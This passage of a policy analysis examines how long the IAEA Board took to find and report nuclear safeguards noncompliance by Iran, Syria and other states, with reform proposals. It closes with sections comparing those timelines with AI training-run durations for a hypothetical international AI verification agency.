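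The timing of the referral also fits the diplomacy. Around the end of June 2026, Iran and the United States announced a memorandum to end their war and negotiate a nuclear agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* puts the end of the 60-day negotiating period in August, and the Board's next regular meeting was in September. The sponsors gave as their reason that patience had not produced cooperation, and did not cite the failure of the talks, but winning votes for the referral would have been harder while the talks were still going on.

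The sponsors also had less to gain from an early report after September 2025. Sanctions were the main thing the Council could have given them, and snapback had already restored six sanctions resolutions. The Council also already had information on Iran, because Grossi was sending it reports under those resolutions. When the Board finally acted, it asked him to forward his latest report with the new resolution and two earlier ones, according to IntelliNews.

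Nobody expected Russia and China to let a new measure against Iran through the Council without a veto. In 2005 the likely veto had been a reason to wait, because the Europeans and Americans hoped to win Russia and China over, and eventually did. There was little sign of that hope in 2025 and 2026, and Russia and China voted against the resolutions of November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026.

The prospect of a veto was much the same in September 2026 as in June 2025, so it cannot explain why the Board reported Iran on one date and not the other. But because a veto was likely to block any action, governments that wanted to keep talks alive lost little by postponing a report. If new sanctions had been available as soon as the case reached the Council, the sponsors would have had more reason to hurry, though Iran's supporters on the Board would also have had more reason to resist.

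Snapback is a useful comparison because it involved the same accused state and the same two opponents with vetoes, and the three European governments that started it also co-sponsored the Board's resolutions. It took 30 days because the sanctions would return unless the Council acted to stop them, whereas the Board's report, which required the Board to act, took 454 days.

### Was there a second finding in June 2026?

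Some accounts date the start of the reporting stage differently. Kelsey Davenport and Shaghayegh Chris Rostampour wrote in Arms Control Today in October 2026 that the Board had found Iran in noncompliance in June 2026 because Iran had refused access to bombed sites and had not updated its accounts of nuclear material. IntelliNews refers to findings in June 2025 and June 2026. If the Board had made a separate finding on 10 June 2026, it would have reported that finding within 91 days.

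The resolution of that date, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), does not support this. The Board "recalls" that Iran's failures constitute noncompliance and refers for the details to the Secretariat's report of May 2025, which predates the strikes. It does not "find" anything new. Three months later, the sponsors said that the June 2026 resolution had recalled the 2025 finding and called it a reaffirmation.

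Davenport and Rostampour seem to have read the resolution as a finding on denied access. They probably did not just write the wrong year, since the reasons they give belong to the period after the strikes. Their reading is understandable, because the Board regretted Iran's "continued failure to remedy its non-compliance" and counted the denial of access as part of that failure. The Board also repeated that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons, which is the condition for making a report under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement. The Board had grounds for a second finding but did not make one, so the 454 days run from June 2025.

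### What Iran, Russia and China objected to

After the September 2026 vote, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, denied any noncompliance and said the conduct the Board complained of resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. That explanation does not answer the 2025 finding, which the Board made before the attacks and which concerned unanswered questions going back to 2019.

It is a better answer to the complaint about access. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The sponsors replied, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that according to the IAEA no technical or nuclear safety problem currently prevented inspections, and that Iran could not suspend its agreement under any circumstances. But inspectors could also face military attack, as well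 as contamination and collapsing buildings. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the United States, one of the sponsors, had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that same week.

The danger to inspectors does not explain everything Iran withheld, because Iran could have sent the IAEA an account of its uranium without admitting anyone. It has not even given the precise location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, whose existence it declared in 2025. Iran may well fear that Israel or the United States would bomb the plant if they knew where it was. That motive is understandable, but the safeguards agreement makes no exception for it, and the IAEA cannot do its job without the information.

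China, Iran and Russia also objected on legal grounds. They called the 2025 finding politically motivated and "far-fetched", and said the referral lacked a legal basis. They also argued that the Council's resolution endorsing the 2015 deal had expired on 18 October 2025, that the Europeans had not validly restored the older sanctions, and that Grossi therefore had no mandate to report on them. Even if they were right about the sanctions, this would not affect the referral, because the IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report noncompliance.

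They had a stronger case when they complained that the sponsors' draft did not mention the attacks. The June 2026 resolution had not mentioned them either, although the sponsors had acknowledged in a speech that Iran faced "extenuating circumstances". A sentence about the strikes would not have weakened the resolution legally, but the United States would have had to sponsor criticism of its own bombing.

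The sponsors' insistence that reporting is "not optional" is also hard to reconcile with their having proposed the first deferral. They can fairly say that the Statute sets no date for reporting. But without a set date, the eventual referral had visibly become a political choice, and Iran's supporters could portray it as one.

Support for the sponsors nevertheless grew between November 2025 and September 2026. Votes in favour rose from 19 to 23, abstentions fell from 12 to 8, and China, Russia and Niger remained the only opponents. The Board's membership did not change in that period, because elections take place later in September, so the sponsors must have won over abstainers. Chile and Peru were named as co-sponsors in September but not in June.

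### After the referral

The Security Council's first vote on a related matter came eight days later, on a US draft to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the restored sanctions. The draft received 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia said the Iranian nuclear issue was no longer on the Council's agenda.

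Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said on 24 September that his country would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. By November that had not happened. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, but promised to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). On 19 November Najafi said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

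In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, which its inspectors had still not seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran also had not let them return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025.

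## What the delays cost, what they bought, and proposals to shorten them

Iran's first case is the best one for judging whether delay was worthwhile, because the Board had the evidence in November 2003 and chose to wait. In Syria's case, most of the time went into getting evidence. Iran's 2025 case is harder to judge because the bombing of its nuclear sites changed too much else at once.

### The case against waiting

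In their 2012 history of the Board's decision, Gerami and Goldschmidt argue that a noncompliance finding in November 2003 would have let the Security Council make Iran's voluntary suspension of enrichment legally binding. The Council could have done this before the conversion plant at Esfahan was running and before Iran had a stock of uranium hexafluoride gas. They add that once the Board had spared Iran a finding, it could hardly make one against states with smaller breaches.

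Goldschmidt (2018) writes in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* that "three crucial years were lost." The Board called on Iran in September 2003 to suspend all enrichment-related activities, but only the Security Council can make such a demand binding, and by his account it first did so in December 2006. In November 2003 Iran had no working plant for making uranium hexafluoride and no working centrifuge plant at Natanz, and it had not started building its heavy-water reactor at Arak. By early 2006, he says, nobody could have compelled Iran to return to that position.

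The dates in the IAEA's reports support him on Esfahan but not on Natanz. Iran began its first large test at Esfahan in August 2004 and restarted the plant in August 2005, both times while the Board was holding back. At Natanz, Iran first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge in June 2003, before the Secretariat had finished its full report. After the suspension, it resumed that work a week after the Board had reported Iran to the Council.

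The delay gave Iran time to learn to make the gas needed for enrichment, but Iran did not use that time to enrich uranium. Inspectors found a pilot plant at Natanz in February 2003 that was ready to start, and Iran fed it no uranium for 27 months after November 2003. Christopher Ford, who attended Board meetings for the US State Department from 2003, is therefore too harsh when he writes in *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"* (2009) that Iran turned Natanz "from a hole in the ground into an operational enrichment plant" while the Board dithered.

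The Board was also responsible for only part of the three lost years. It reported Iran to the Council 801 days after its November 2003 meeting, and the Council took another ten months to adopt the resolution that Goldschmidt counts as binding. If the Board had reported Iran in November 2003 and the Council had moved at the same pace, the order would have come in late September 2004, after the Esfahan test had begun. A prompt finding could therefore have stopped the plant before it ran only if the Council had acted faster than it did in 2006.

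The Board's next actions give the argument about precedent some support. Goldschmidt points out in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that when the Board closed South Korea's case without a finding in November 2004, it had not yet found Iran in noncompliance for much graver breaches. He thinks that in Egypt's case, three months later, governors probably had the South Korean outcome in mind and did not want to class Egypt with Iran. Egypt had failed to declare some fuel rods enriched to 10 per cent and 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used to make centrifuge gas. Iran had used about 400 kilograms of the same compound in undeclared experiments.

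But the Board's leniency towards Iran did not stop it from finding Libya in noncompliance in March 2004, a finding to which Libya did not object. In *Safeguards Noncompliance*, Goldschmidt also accepts that the Board undid part of the damage in 2005, when it based its finding against Iran on the 2003 report.

### The case for waiting

John Carlson, who headed Australia's safeguards office, thought it was clear in 2003 that Iran was in noncompliance. He explains in *Defining Noncompliance* that governments still held back because they feared Iran would stop cooperating or even leave the NPT, and because they doubted the Security Council could agree on a response.

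The delay had some benefits. Natanz stood idle, Iran applied the Additional Protocol, and inspectors got Iran to make a series of corrections to its earlier accounts. Iran's promise to the three European governments in October 2003 was narrower than the Board's demand, since it covered enrichment but not everything related to it. On 10 November, however, Iran told the IAEA that it would also not produce feed material for enrichment, without which it could not make enriched uranium from its own supplies. The wider promise lasted only until the summer of 2004.

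The cooperation also had limits. In September 2005 the IAEA reported that even the Additional Protocol was not enough in Iran's case, and that it also needed access to individuals, procurement records, dual-use equipment and certain military workshops. The Board could not make Iran provide this access.

Iraq was a different reason for patience. Findlay recounts that by early 2003 Hans Blix, ElBaradei's predecessor, thought inspections there were finding so little that the file on Iraq's past nuclear breaches could essentially be closed. The United States opposed this, fearing it would make the Council less likely to approve an invasion. The nuclear weapons programme that the invasion was supposed to stop turned out not to exist. This is a good reason to give inspectors time when the evidence is thin, but a weaker reason for the Board's restraint in November 2003, because by then Iran itself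 had admitted enriching uranium and separating plutonium.

Peter Jenkins, a former British governor on the Board, argues that governments manage proliferation better when they are free to give a state the benefit of the doubt or to postpone a finding while diplomats work. Findlay largely agrees, but he warns that a state may use the time to hide or destroy evidence, and he thinks Iran and Syria both stalled deliberately.

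### What each side has to assume

The critics must assume that the Security Council would have acted in late 2003 or 2004, when France, Britain, Russia and China could each have vetoed action. France and Britain had just made a deal that depended on keeping Iran away from the Council, and Russia and China wanted the IAEA to handle the case.

The North Korean case shows that a prompt report from the Board does not guarantee a prompt response from the Council. The Board reported North Korea on the day it made its finding, in April 1993, and the next month the Council called on the country to reconsider its withdrawal from the NPT. Goldschmidt notes that for the next 13 years the Council passed no resolution condemning North Korea. It imposed its first binding measures in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. He blames the delay mainly on China, which opposed effective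 sanctions until 2017.

The critics must also assume that Iran would have obeyed the Council. It did not obey the resolutions that the Council adopted from 2006 on (six, by the Congressional Research Service's count). Goldschmidt answers that those resolutions came too late and that their sanctions were mild. Iran had less to give up in 2003, and it had just met the Board's October deadline under the threat of referral. But a state that makes concessions to avoid referral may withdraw them once it is referred, as Iran did in February 2006.

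Iran kept cooperating with inspectors after the Board found it in noncompliance in September 2005, and stopped only when the Board voted to report it to the Security Council. This casts doubt on the defense of the delay, which has to assume that a finding in November 2003 would have ended the suspension and the inspections. The comparison is imperfect, since Iran had already restarted Esfahan by September 2005 and so had less left to withdraw. Still, it suggests that Iran minded the report to the Council much more than the finding.

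Three days before the June 2025 Board meeting, the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a Washington research group, argued that a referral need not end the IAEA's efforts to get answers from Iran. The Board did not test this, because it found Iran in noncompliance without referring it. Iran still suspended cooperation within weeks, 14 months before the Board referred it. Delaying the referral did not preserve access, although Iran might have behaved differently if Israel and the United States had not bombed it.

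On this evidence, the Board could probably have found Iran in noncompliance in November 2003, kept the report to the Council in reserve, and lost little of what the delay achieved. The finding would also have set a sounder precedent for the South Korean and Egyptian cases. The larger benefit that Gerami and Goldschmidt claim, a binding suspension, would still have required the Council to act.

### Readier special inspections

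Special inspections could shorten the evidence stage. Heinonen told Findlay that ElBaradei held cases back until they were clearer, which gave the guilty party time to fix the problem before inspectors returned. Carlson gave Findlay an example from South Korea, which had signed an Additional Protocol but not yet ratified it. When inspectors asked to see a laboratory, officials told them to come back in a year, which was long enough to remove any traces.

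Goldschmidt wants deadlines for access. He argues that in November 2008 the Board should have given Syria 30 days to open the suspected sites and provide documents, and then had the Director General make a special inspection. Instead, the Secretariat spent another 916 days asking. Goldschmidt would also have inspectors report any denial of access that lasts more than a few days, unless there is a legitimate safety reason. Where the safeguards agreement gives the IAEA a right to enter, he would treat the denial itself as noncompliance.

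The main objection is that the IAEA needs political backing to demand a special inspection, even though it does not need the Board's formal approval. In early 2010, when Syria was refusing a regular inspection at a declared research reactor, Heinonen said he would need to see strong support for that inspection before he could believe that member states would support a special one. A British foreign-policy adviser told Amano, who was already dealing with Iran, that he "cannot slay too many dragons at once".

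This reform needs no new rule, since the IAEA has had the power all along, but the agency has not used it more readily. According to UNIDIR, as of 2020 the IAEA had made no such request since the one to North Korea in 1993.

### A definition of noncompliance, or guidelines

During the South Korean case in November 2004, Australia proposed that the Board find a way to measure how serious a breach is. It suggested reserving the word "noncompliance" for breaches that might affect international peace and security. The British government later said it also wanted a common understanding of the term.

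Carlson worked the Australian idea out into a set of questions for governors:

- Has nuclear material gone to weapons, or to unknown purposes that could include weapons?
- Did the undeclared work involve enrichment or reprocessing, and did the state mean to scale it up?
- Do the breaches form a pattern that would fit a weapons programme?
- Is the state obstructing inspectors, so that they cannot rule out further undeclared work?
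- What is the state's overall record?

He also argues that governors should use the balance of probabilities as their standard of proof. If a state has deliberately left nuclear material undeclared, he thinks they should presume that the purpose was not peaceful until the state shows otherwise.

Guidelines of this kind would mainly shorten the decision stage by making it harder for a governor to say that the rules are unclear. An agreed standard of proof might shorten the evidence stage too. The Secretariat might have taken the Syrian case to the Board earlier if it had known that it only had to show that the site was probably a reactor.

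In 2011, Hibbs warned that a strict definition could prevent the Board from making a finding in an unusual case and could show a state how to cheat without meeting the definition. Jenkins shares the first worry, and he expects non-aligned governments to resist any reform that strengthens enforcement but offers them nothing on disarmament or peaceful nuclear technology. Findlay points out that an accused state would contest nearly every important word in Carlson's list, such as "significant" or "intention". Findlay also rejects the Australian test, because judging threats to peace is the Council's job and because small breaches can mean very different things, since North Korea's turned out to be signs of a weapons programme and South Korea's did not.

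Guidelines would have done little to shorten the decision stage in Iran's case, the longest on record. Carlson himself thought Iran's noncompliance was obvious in 2003, and the governors who held back were worried about the consequences of saying so.

The Board had adopted no guidelines when Carlson wrote in 2009, although some members were still discussing them informally. Findlay found none in 2015, and in 2020 Heinonen was still explaining the term "noncompliance" with examples from the Secretariat's glossary.

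### Treating every special report as a report of noncompliance

Goldschmidt has proposed a simpler rule. Any report the Director General sends the Board about a particular state, apart from the annual report on safeguards in all states, would count as a report of noncompliance unless it explicitly said otherwise. It would then no longer matter whether the Director General wrote "breach" or "non-compliance". Goldschmidt also wanted the Board to go back and find South Korea and Egypt in noncompliance.

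The rule is meant to shorten the decision stage. It would have given the Board a report of Iranian noncompliance as early as June 2003. But Goldschmidt would let the Board decline to make a formal finding if it thought the circumstances did not warrant one, so governors who wanted to wait for the European talks could still have done so.

Carlson rejects the approach as too rigid, and warns that sending the Council cases with no bearing on peace would trivialise noncompliance. Findlay adds that a cautious Director General could use the exception every time, and that reopening the two old cases "smacks of double jeopardy". Goldschmidt anticipated another objection, that the Secretariat might play down serious breaches by putting them in the annual report, to avoid accusing anyone. He thinks this unlikely, because the IAEA would lose credibility if it played down a breach that later proved to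 be part of something larger. The Board did not take up the rule, and Findlay was still discussing it as a proposal six years later.

### Reporting "for information purposes only"

The Board invented this formula for Romania and reused it for Libya. Goldschmidt would have the Board normally use it for any state that admits its breaches and helps to correct them. If a state conceals and stalls, he would have the Board report it for action "without delay". Findlay opposes automatic rules in general, but he too thinks the Board should report every case of noncompliance to the Council at least for information, including current cases that do not threaten peace.

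The reform would shorten the reporting stage directly. It could also shorten the decision stage, since governors agree to a finding more easily when no penalty follows. Libya's experience is encouraging, because being reported evidently did not prevent it from being rewarded for giving up its weapons programmes. The Council met 43 days after the Board's finding, and its president welcomed Libya's cooperation. That same month the United States stopped applying one of its sanctions laws to Libya, and in 2008 Libya took a seat on the Council.

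But the formula has no basis in the Statute or the safeguards agreements, and it does not bind the Security Council. Once a case reaches the Council, any member can propose sanctions. Findlay observes that Directors General have their own reason to keep cases at the IAEA, because the Council tends to ask for more inspections and reports without providing more money.

A milder label would also probably not have reassured Iran. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006 even though the Council was not due to act before the Board's next meeting. The formula suits a state that has decided to cooperate, and such states have not caused the long delays.

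The Board has never made the formula a general rule. The difference between the two kinds of report may matter less now that the Council is so divided. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, argues that the September 2026 referral was valuable as a political message that Iran still had to meet its safeguards commitments despite the war.

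### A standing Security Council resolution

Goldschmidt's most ambitious proposal concerns what happens after a finding. He set it out at length in a 2008 study for Harvard's Belfer Center and the Carnegie Endowment, *IAEA Safeguards*. The Council would adopt a general resolution in advance, naming no state, under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind all members. In the version he published in Arms Control Today after September 2009, the resolution would work in three steps:

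1. If a state in noncompliance does not cooperate adequately, the IAEA can ask the Council for help, and the Council automatically orders the state to give inspectors wider access than the Additional Protocol provides.
2. If the Director General cannot report within 60 days that the state is fully complying with this order, the Council orders it to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing.
3. If the state still refuses, the Council calls on all countries to suspend military cooperation with it, including arms supplies. Goldschmidt chose this penalty because it would not hurt ordinary citizens.

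By 2018 he had changed the plan. The state would have to suspend all its fuel-cycle work at once and accept safeguards on each plant that would stay in force even if the state left the NPT. After 60 days the Council would only have to meet immediately to adopt sanctions. It would not fix their severity in advance, and the permanent members would keep their vetoes.

The resolution would mainly save time in the Council, such as the ten months that followed the Board's report on Iran in 2006. Goldschmidt also expects it to speed up the Board. He writes that if the resolution had existed before 2002, the three European foreign ministers would not have made their deal in Tehran. But it is at least as likely to slow the Board down. The Europeans kept the Board from making a finding because of what a finding might lead to. If a finding had led straight to binding orders, they would have had even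 more reason to prevent one.

Ford likes the idea of automatic action but doubts that it would work. Action would go ahead unless all five permanent members were willing to let the Council stop it, whereas now any one of them can block it. The real decision would therefore pass to the Board in Vienna, which he had watched become bitterly politicised over Iran. He sees no reason why Russia or China would agree to that. He also worries that a state could escape penalties too easily, by opening each secret site after inspectors had discovered it, while keeping its weapons ambitions.

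These criticisms apply more strongly to a plan by Bennett Ramberg, another former State Department official, which Ford discusses alongside Goldschmidt's. Under Ramberg's plan, the Council would demand a remedy in the first week, suspend all trade with the state in the third, and move to military action in the ninth. Ford thinks governments might accept the most modest part of Goldschmidt's plan, the extra powers for inspectors.

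The permanent members did once accept an automatic mechanism, the snapback of sanctions on Iran, but they agreed to it only for that state, for ten years, and as part of a deal Iran had accepted. Goldschmidt argues that a general rule should be easier to negotiate than a response to a crisis, because nobody knows which state it will apply to. But Russia and China may think they can guess which state that would be.

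Governments also feared that Iran would leave the NPT, and he has proposed a companion resolution for states that do. The Council would declare such a withdrawal a threat to peace and meet at once to consider sanctions. Each permanent member would state that it did not intend to veto them if it was the only one opposed. That statement would not be legally binding, and it would not help when two permanent members object together, as Russia and China have done over Iran.

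The Council has adopted neither resolution. In Resolution 1887, of September 2009, it emphasised that noncompliance must be brought to its attention, but the resolution's recommendations do not bind states. Goldschmidt wrote in 2018 that governments had taken no steps since 2003 comparable to creating the Additional Protocol after the Iraqi case. When the Board reported Iran again in September 2026, no automatic measures followed.

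## How the length of an AI training run compares with the time a finding takes

No international agency checks how governments and companies train AI models. Researchers studying how one might work have looked to the IAEA for methods. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), for instance, assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools for possible use on AI. But the IAEA's Board has sometimes taken years to find a state in noncompliance, and a training run, the continuous computation that produces an AI model, can finish in months. A run usually occupies thousands of chips. If governments agreed to ban runs above a certain size, an agency would have to act before a forbidden run ended in order to stop it.

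### How long runs last

The leading developers seldom publish their training schedules, so most figures are estimates. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 chips. The research institute Epoch AI compared 38 of the largest language models since 2020 and found that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year, doubling roughly every two years.

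Epoch expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because beyond that a developer would do better to start later. If the developer must finish by a fixed date, starting later gives it better chips and methods but less time to use them. If technology improves at a steady rate of g per year, a run that starts S years from now and ends D years from now achieves a result proportional to e^(g × S) × (D − S), which is greatest when the run lasts 1/g years.

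*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* calculates that with progress in chips alone, g is about 0.281 and the limit is 42.6 months. Epoch estimates that chips improve 1.35-fold a year per dollar and algorithms improve threefold. Together that is 4.05-fold, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4, and the limit, 1/g, is 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

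Longer runs would give an agency more time, but the trend could reverse. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch's range, the same formula would put the limit below six months. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. The limit is also only economic. A developer with enough chips can finish sooner by using more of them at once, much as a state can enrich uranium sooner by running more centrifuges.

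### Initial training and reinforcement learning

Developers train a model in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as math problems and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published an unusually full training calendar for one of its models in *Olmo 3* (2025). The run took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pretraining and two short follow-up stages took 47 of those days. Later training took the other nine, including about five days of final reinforcement learning, of which one was lost to technical faults. Olmo 3 is much smaller than the leading commercial models, so its calendar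 is a better guide to how a run's time is divided than to how long a frontier run takes.

After the release, the developers continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips and got a better model, Olmo 3.1. This extra training used only about 12 per cent as much chip time as the main pretraining phase.

Small training runs after pretraining can make a model much more capable. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting unseen data after pretraining. GPT-4o had an overall capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. He also cites Anthropic's warning that limiting pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

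An agency would have to decide which computations its rules cover. If they covered only pretraining, a developer could pretrain a model lawfully and then use reinforcement learning to make it far more capable. If they also covered reinforcement learning, some of the runs would be very short, and a 21-day run could start and finish between two monthly inspections.

### The IAEA's own yardstick

The IAEA has long had to plan for violations that take weeks. Its safeguards glossary gives an estimated "conversion time" for each kind of nuclear material, which is the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else, and they exclude transport and final assembly. The agency derived its timeliness goals from these estimates, and the goals help determine how often inspectors visit. The table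 combines the conversion times in the current glossary, published in 2022, with the timeliness goals stated in the 2001 edition.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in other unirradiated forms | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
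| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the glossary's principle that detection time should roughly equal conversion time. The one-month goal is looser than that, so a state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have bomb parts well before the next one. The IAEA may allow even longer intervals for states where it is satisfied that nothing is undeclared.

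The goals also cover only the sudden removal of material from a facility that inspectors already visit, so they could not have exposed the reactor at Dair Alzour, which Syria never declared. Inspectors also need access to meet the goals. Iran's highly enriched uranium falls under the strictest goal, one month, but Iran has not accounted for it since June 2025.

The detection goals of one month, three months and one year do not limit how long the Board may take to decide what the inspectors' discovery means. In Iran's first case the Board took 684 days, more than 22 times the shortest goal.

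A 100-day AI training run lasts longer than it would take to turn stolen plutonium into bomb parts. Getting the material takes a nuclear programme much longer, because it requires a reactor or an enrichment plant that takes years to build. Large AI models need data centres, which also take a long time to build, so whether an agency could keep up depends partly on how early it starts monitoring.

### When a finding would come in time

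Counting from the start of a forbidden run, an agency can stop it only if

detection + report + decision + enforcement < length of the run,

with every term in days. If the run becomes unlawful only when it passes some threshold of computation, the right-hand side shrinks to the time left after that point.

In an invented example, a training run lasts 100 days. Inspectors need 20 days to notice it and 30 to write a report. The agency's board meets once a quarter, so if reports arrive at random times, the average wait for a meeting is 45 days. A finding therefore takes 95 days on average if the board decides at its first meeting, which leaves five days to make the developer stop.

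The wait for the next meeting could be anything from zero to 90 days, so there is a large risk that the average doesn't show. If detection and reporting take 50 days, there is only a 56 per cent chance that the next meeting falls before the run ends. If enforcement then takes ten days, the chance of stopping the run drops to 44 per cent.

The IAEA's Secretariat avoids much of this wait by timing its reports to the Board's regular meetings. The next table uses the same invented 50 days for detection and reporting, and adds the time for decision stages from the IAEA's record. It applies these times to three training runs: one as long as the whole Olmo 3 calendar, the 100-day example, and one of 260 days, which is close to Epoch's economic limit.

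| Decision stage | Days used before enforcement | 56-day run | 100-day run | 260-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days (Iran, 2025) | 62 | 6 days too late | 38 days left | 198 days left |
| 16 days (Syria, 2011) | 66 | 10 days too late | 34 days left | 194 days left |
| 45 days (average quarterly wait) | 95 | 39 days too late | 5 days left | 165 days left |
| 684 days (Iran, 2005) | 734 | 678 days too late | 634 days too late | 474 days too late |

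A developer could complete nearly seven consecutive 100-day training runs in the time the Board took to decide Iran's first case. If an AI agency decided as quickly as the Board did on Syria, it would have about a month to stop even the 100-day run.

But the short decision stages make the IAEA look faster than it was, because they followed evidence stages of nearly four years for Syria and about six for Iran. The hypothetical 50 days are about as short as Romania's evidence stage, the shortest on record. Only the findings on Romania and Libya came within 100 days of the first sign of a breach. Both governments had confessed, which a government in the middle of a secret training run is unlikely to do.

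The time needed for enforcement is just as uncertain. Five days would be enough if someone had the authority to cut the power or lock the chips at once, but not for a process like the IAEA's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council. After the IAEA Board's 2006 report, the Council took almost six months to make its first binding demand of Iran and more than ten months to impose sanctions.

### What the agency can still do after the run

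Stopping a run late achieves less than the inequality suggests, because developers save copies of the unfinished model during training, partly so that they can resume after a crash. The Allen Institute published such copies for Olmo 3. A developer who has to stop on day 95 of 100 keeps a model with nearly all of its training. Uranium is similar, since most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb is done by the time the material reaches 60 per cent.

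The bigger difference comes after the run, because a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy, send to another country and use wherever there are enough suitable chips. A reactor stays where it is, and at Dair Alzour excavators could still uncover the cooling system 19 years after the air strike. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that a state hands over or watch the state dismantle a plant, but they would have much more trouble confirming that a developer had deleted every copy of a model.

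Some parts of nuclear technology are also easy to copy. Libya had documents on how to design a bomb, and Iran had drawings of centrifuges. But a state still needs a plant and nuclear material to use them, whereas it needs only chips to run a finished AI model.

A finding made after training ends could still be useful, because serving a large model to many users takes a lot of computing power, and an agency could control the chips that provide it. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement. An agency that missed the training run could use that time to keep the model off the market or set conditions for its use. This would help against a company that wants customers, but it would do little against a government that secretly uses the model as soon as it is finished.

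Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest combining close monitoring of the data centre with security strong enough to prevent a finished model's files from leaving it. The model would then stay in one place, as a reactor does. This works only if the security is in place before the training run ends, and the developer would have to cooperate.

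The prospect of a finding can also deter a government. If it expects to lose its supply of chips two years later, it may decide against a forbidden run even if nobody could stop it. This deterrence depends more on the penalty than on the speed of the finding, and the record of penalizing nuclear violations is poor. The Security Council took no action on Syria after the IAEA Board reported it in 2011.

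### Data centres take longer to build

An agency would have much more time if it counted from the start of data center construction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a capacity of one gigawatt, enough electricity for about a million American homes, for the large American sites Epoch was tracking in late 2025. By November 2026, the largest sites were going from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Ordinary projects can be slower. Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026) reports that in most American markets the building shell alone takes 18 to 24 months, and the average wait for power is four years.

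Even at the fastest of these sites, with one year of construction followed by a 100-day run, an agency would have 465 days. That is almost five times as long as the 95-day process in the example, but less than half the 1,137 days from the first public sign to the first finding on Iran.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI identifies them by their cooling equipment, which it measures on satellite images and checks against building permits and company statements. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and in November it published an estimate for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch says that low-resolution images are available about every three days, but that clouds can obscure the sites and its estimates of cooling capacity can be off by a factor of two.

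The IAEA did not learn of Syria's reactor until about seven years after construction began. That is a reason not to rely too much on satellites, but Syria had disguised the building's purpose. A data centre is harder to disguise because the heat it must release reveals it.

It is hard to tell from above what a data centre's chips are computing, because the same building can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and the two look much the same. Building a data centre is also lawful unless governments agree otherwise, so an agency that sees one being built learns where to look but has not found a breach. Construction gives only one warning, because once the site opens, its owner can start one training run after another without building anything more.

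Smaller developers do not need to build data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, renting chips for less than $30 million involves almost no delay, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. Olmo 3's entire training schedule would have cost $2.75 million at market prices. Construction therefore gives an agency extra time mainly with the largest models.

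### Continuous records from the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings. Epoch's methods work on companies that file permits and advertise their projects, but Scher and Thiergart are concerned with a government that is trying to cheat and might hide a data centre. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips where they are made and track them from there.

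They also describe a register in which a data centre would record everything its chips do. Inspectors would check the register, for example by repeating some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the unaccounted-for chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

The IAEA already does something similar at some nuclear fuel plants, where operators send it data on their work in near real time and inspectors make random visits at short notice to check the data. For AI, such records could shorten the evidence stage considerably, because a gap in the register would show up within days. Suppose detection in the invented example took two days instead of 20, and the report took eight instead of 30. With the average 45-day wait, the total would fall from 95 days to 55, leaving 45 days for enforcement.

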